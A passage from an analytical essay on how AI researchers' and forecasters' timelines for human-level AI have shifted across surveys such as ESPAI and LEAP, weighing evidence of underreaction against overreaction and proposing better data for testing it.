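The shifts between 2022 and 2023 are unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the average answers of people who were asked to name years, after dropping the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would arise in about one in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and about one in 200 for FAOL.

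The remaining alternative explanation is a change in the questionnaire. The team kept the wording of the main questions, but AI Impacts lists changes to the "order and flow" of the survey in 2023. Order may matter a lot for FAOL, which respondents reach after thinking about particular occupations. Completion also rose, from 73% of respondents in 2022 to 95% in 2023. There is no obvious reason for either change to shorten both timelines by the same 35%, so a real change in researchers' opinions is by far the most likely explanation.

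### The same people nine months apart

LEAP can avoid changes in the sample altogether because it asks the same panelists again. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate, on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

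| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

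Most people moved very little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier forecast. Another 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. If rises and falls were equally likely, an imbalance that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The averages are better evidence because they use everyone's answers, but the change in opinion was modest and concerned AI's impact rather than its arrival date. The institute's AGI question has no earlier answers from the same people, so it is unclear whether the panel's answer of 2050 was a change.

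Dropout can still bias a matched panel. The 264 are roughly seven in ten of the experts and superforecasters who started, and those who stopped answering may have changed their views differently from those who stayed.

The public's answers don't fit Carroll's model. If 27% of the public had adopted the experts' view each quarter, the public's average would have risen by at least 0.4 levels in nine months, closing about 61% of the gap. It rose by 0.07, and the gap widened. One reason may be that newspapers regularly report professional inflation forecasts, but hardly any report a panel's average on a scale of technological importance. The public may also have been following different news, such as the fact that AI has not yet had a large effect on jobs.

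### The case for underreaction

The best evidence for underreaction comes from short-term forecasts. Most forecasts about AI in mathematics and coding that have been scored since 2022 underestimated progress, even though forecasters were raising their expectations in those years.

Todd's forecasts show how this can happen, since many of them fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the new trend is the true one, someone who moves halfway makes an error exactly as large as the revision. That is a $\beta$ of 1, close to the 1.2 for professional inflation forecasts. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026.

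He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake underestimates early gains and revises too little. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

Forecasts from other methods have moved the same way. Grace and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and argues that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel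 moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### The case against

Three ESPAI revisions are far too few to test whether one revision predicts the next. The HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, then 13 years earlier, then earlier again. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and the first was too small to count. The first two moves in the FAOL forecast went in opposite directions.

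The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build models of computing power all saw ChatGPT and, later, the first reasoning models. A few large surprises would move their forecasts earlier together even if everyone forecast efficiently.

The same point applies to Todd's forecasts. A forecast halfway between two trends is right for someone who thinks each is equally likely to continue. If progress had fallen back to the older trend in 2025, the same forecast would have looked like an overreaction. We would need many such episodes, including some in which the faster trend stopped, to tell whether a forecaster is cautious or slow to update.

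The 2023 shift may have been too large. The dates for the 32 narrow tasks that ESPAI asked about in both years moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Counting the 14 months between the surveys, the typical task came about 2.2 years closer. Most of those tasks were less than ten years away, so the time remaining probably fell by around a fifth, compared with 35% for HLMI. Researchers thus changed their forecasts most for HLMI, the most distant event, although the previous year had given them the least direct evidence about it. They had just watched a chatbot become world-famous, which might explain the larger shift.

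If researchers had overreacted in 2023, their dates should have moved later again once the excitement faded. The headline result of the 2024 wave was a move to earlier dates. That counts against overreaction, but new models also came out in 2024, and their effect could have hidden a partial reversal.

On balance, underreaction is well supported for benchmark scores in mathematics and coding. It is also a reasonable suspicion for HLMI dates, but nobody has been able to test it there.

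### Can a reader predict the next revision?

The inflation estimate fails when applied to the earlier waves. After the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later in 2022, the estimate would have put the true date near 2197, but in the next wave the forecast moved to 2116. The same calculation is therefore unreliable for HLMI's 13-year shift, where it would put the true date about 15 years before 2047, in the early 2030s.

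The timing doesn't fit either, because the estimate describes revisions from one quarter to the next, while ESPAI's last three waves were 14 months apart. Professional forecasters absorb nearly all of a piece of news within five quarters. If AI researchers were no slower than economists are about inflation, each wave would reflect almost all the news they had not yet absorbed at the previous one. A further large move would then have to come from new events.

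Forecasters who revisit the question every few months sometimes reverse themselves. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than it had forecast in April. Anyone who extended that revision would have expected still later dates in 2026. Instead, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved the dates sharply earlier, and all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

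A better reason to expect earlier dates from the next ESPAI wave is that the last one is two years old. Its respondents answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before FrontierMath scores rose, so their median date for solving a long-unsolved problem, about 2054, has to move. The HLMI date will probably move earlier too, since few researchers will have taken this news as a reason to expect delay. This prediction relies on specific events, so it doesn't need an assumption about underreaction. How far the HLMI date should move depends on how much those events reveal about the slowest tasks, which can't be inferred from past shifts.

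### The data a proper test would need

The regression requires at least two forecasts of the same event, and the event's outcome. HLMI has no outcome yet, but many of LEAP's questions resolve within a year or two. Every quarter, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask panelists, in the same words, to forecast the best FrontierMath score or the METR time horizon at the end of 2027. Each question would then give several revisions and one error for each panelist. Because LEAP follows individuals, the institute could run the regression on both single panelists and their average, as Bordalo and her co-authors did, to find out whether AI experts overreact individually.

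The institute would need to ask a lot of questions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had more than 40 years of quarterly forecasts, and their estimate still had a standard error of 0.5, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. The questions would also need to cover subjects that move for different reasons, such as robotics, company revenue, chip production and the use of AI at work. Ten questions about AI benchmarks that all jump when one company releases a new model provide much less information than ten independent questions.

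For HLMI itself, only Nordhaus's test is possible, because it compares revisions with earlier revisions and needs no outcome. It would work best on the probability of HLMI by a fixed year such as 2040, which avoids the drift in 50% dates. ESPAI's three revisions in eight years aren't enough, but a quarterly question would produce 28 in seven years. Metaculus already stores its forecast history, so somebody could run the test on that now. They would have to exclude old forecasts that users never updated, because these slow the median's movement even if all active users respond to new information at once.

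With a small change, ESPAI could distinguish researchers who changed their minds from researchers who were new to the survey. Grace's team could give each respondent an anonymous code and invite some of the same people to the next wave. Grace thinks some people have probably taken the survey more than once, so a few pairs of responses from the same person may already exist.
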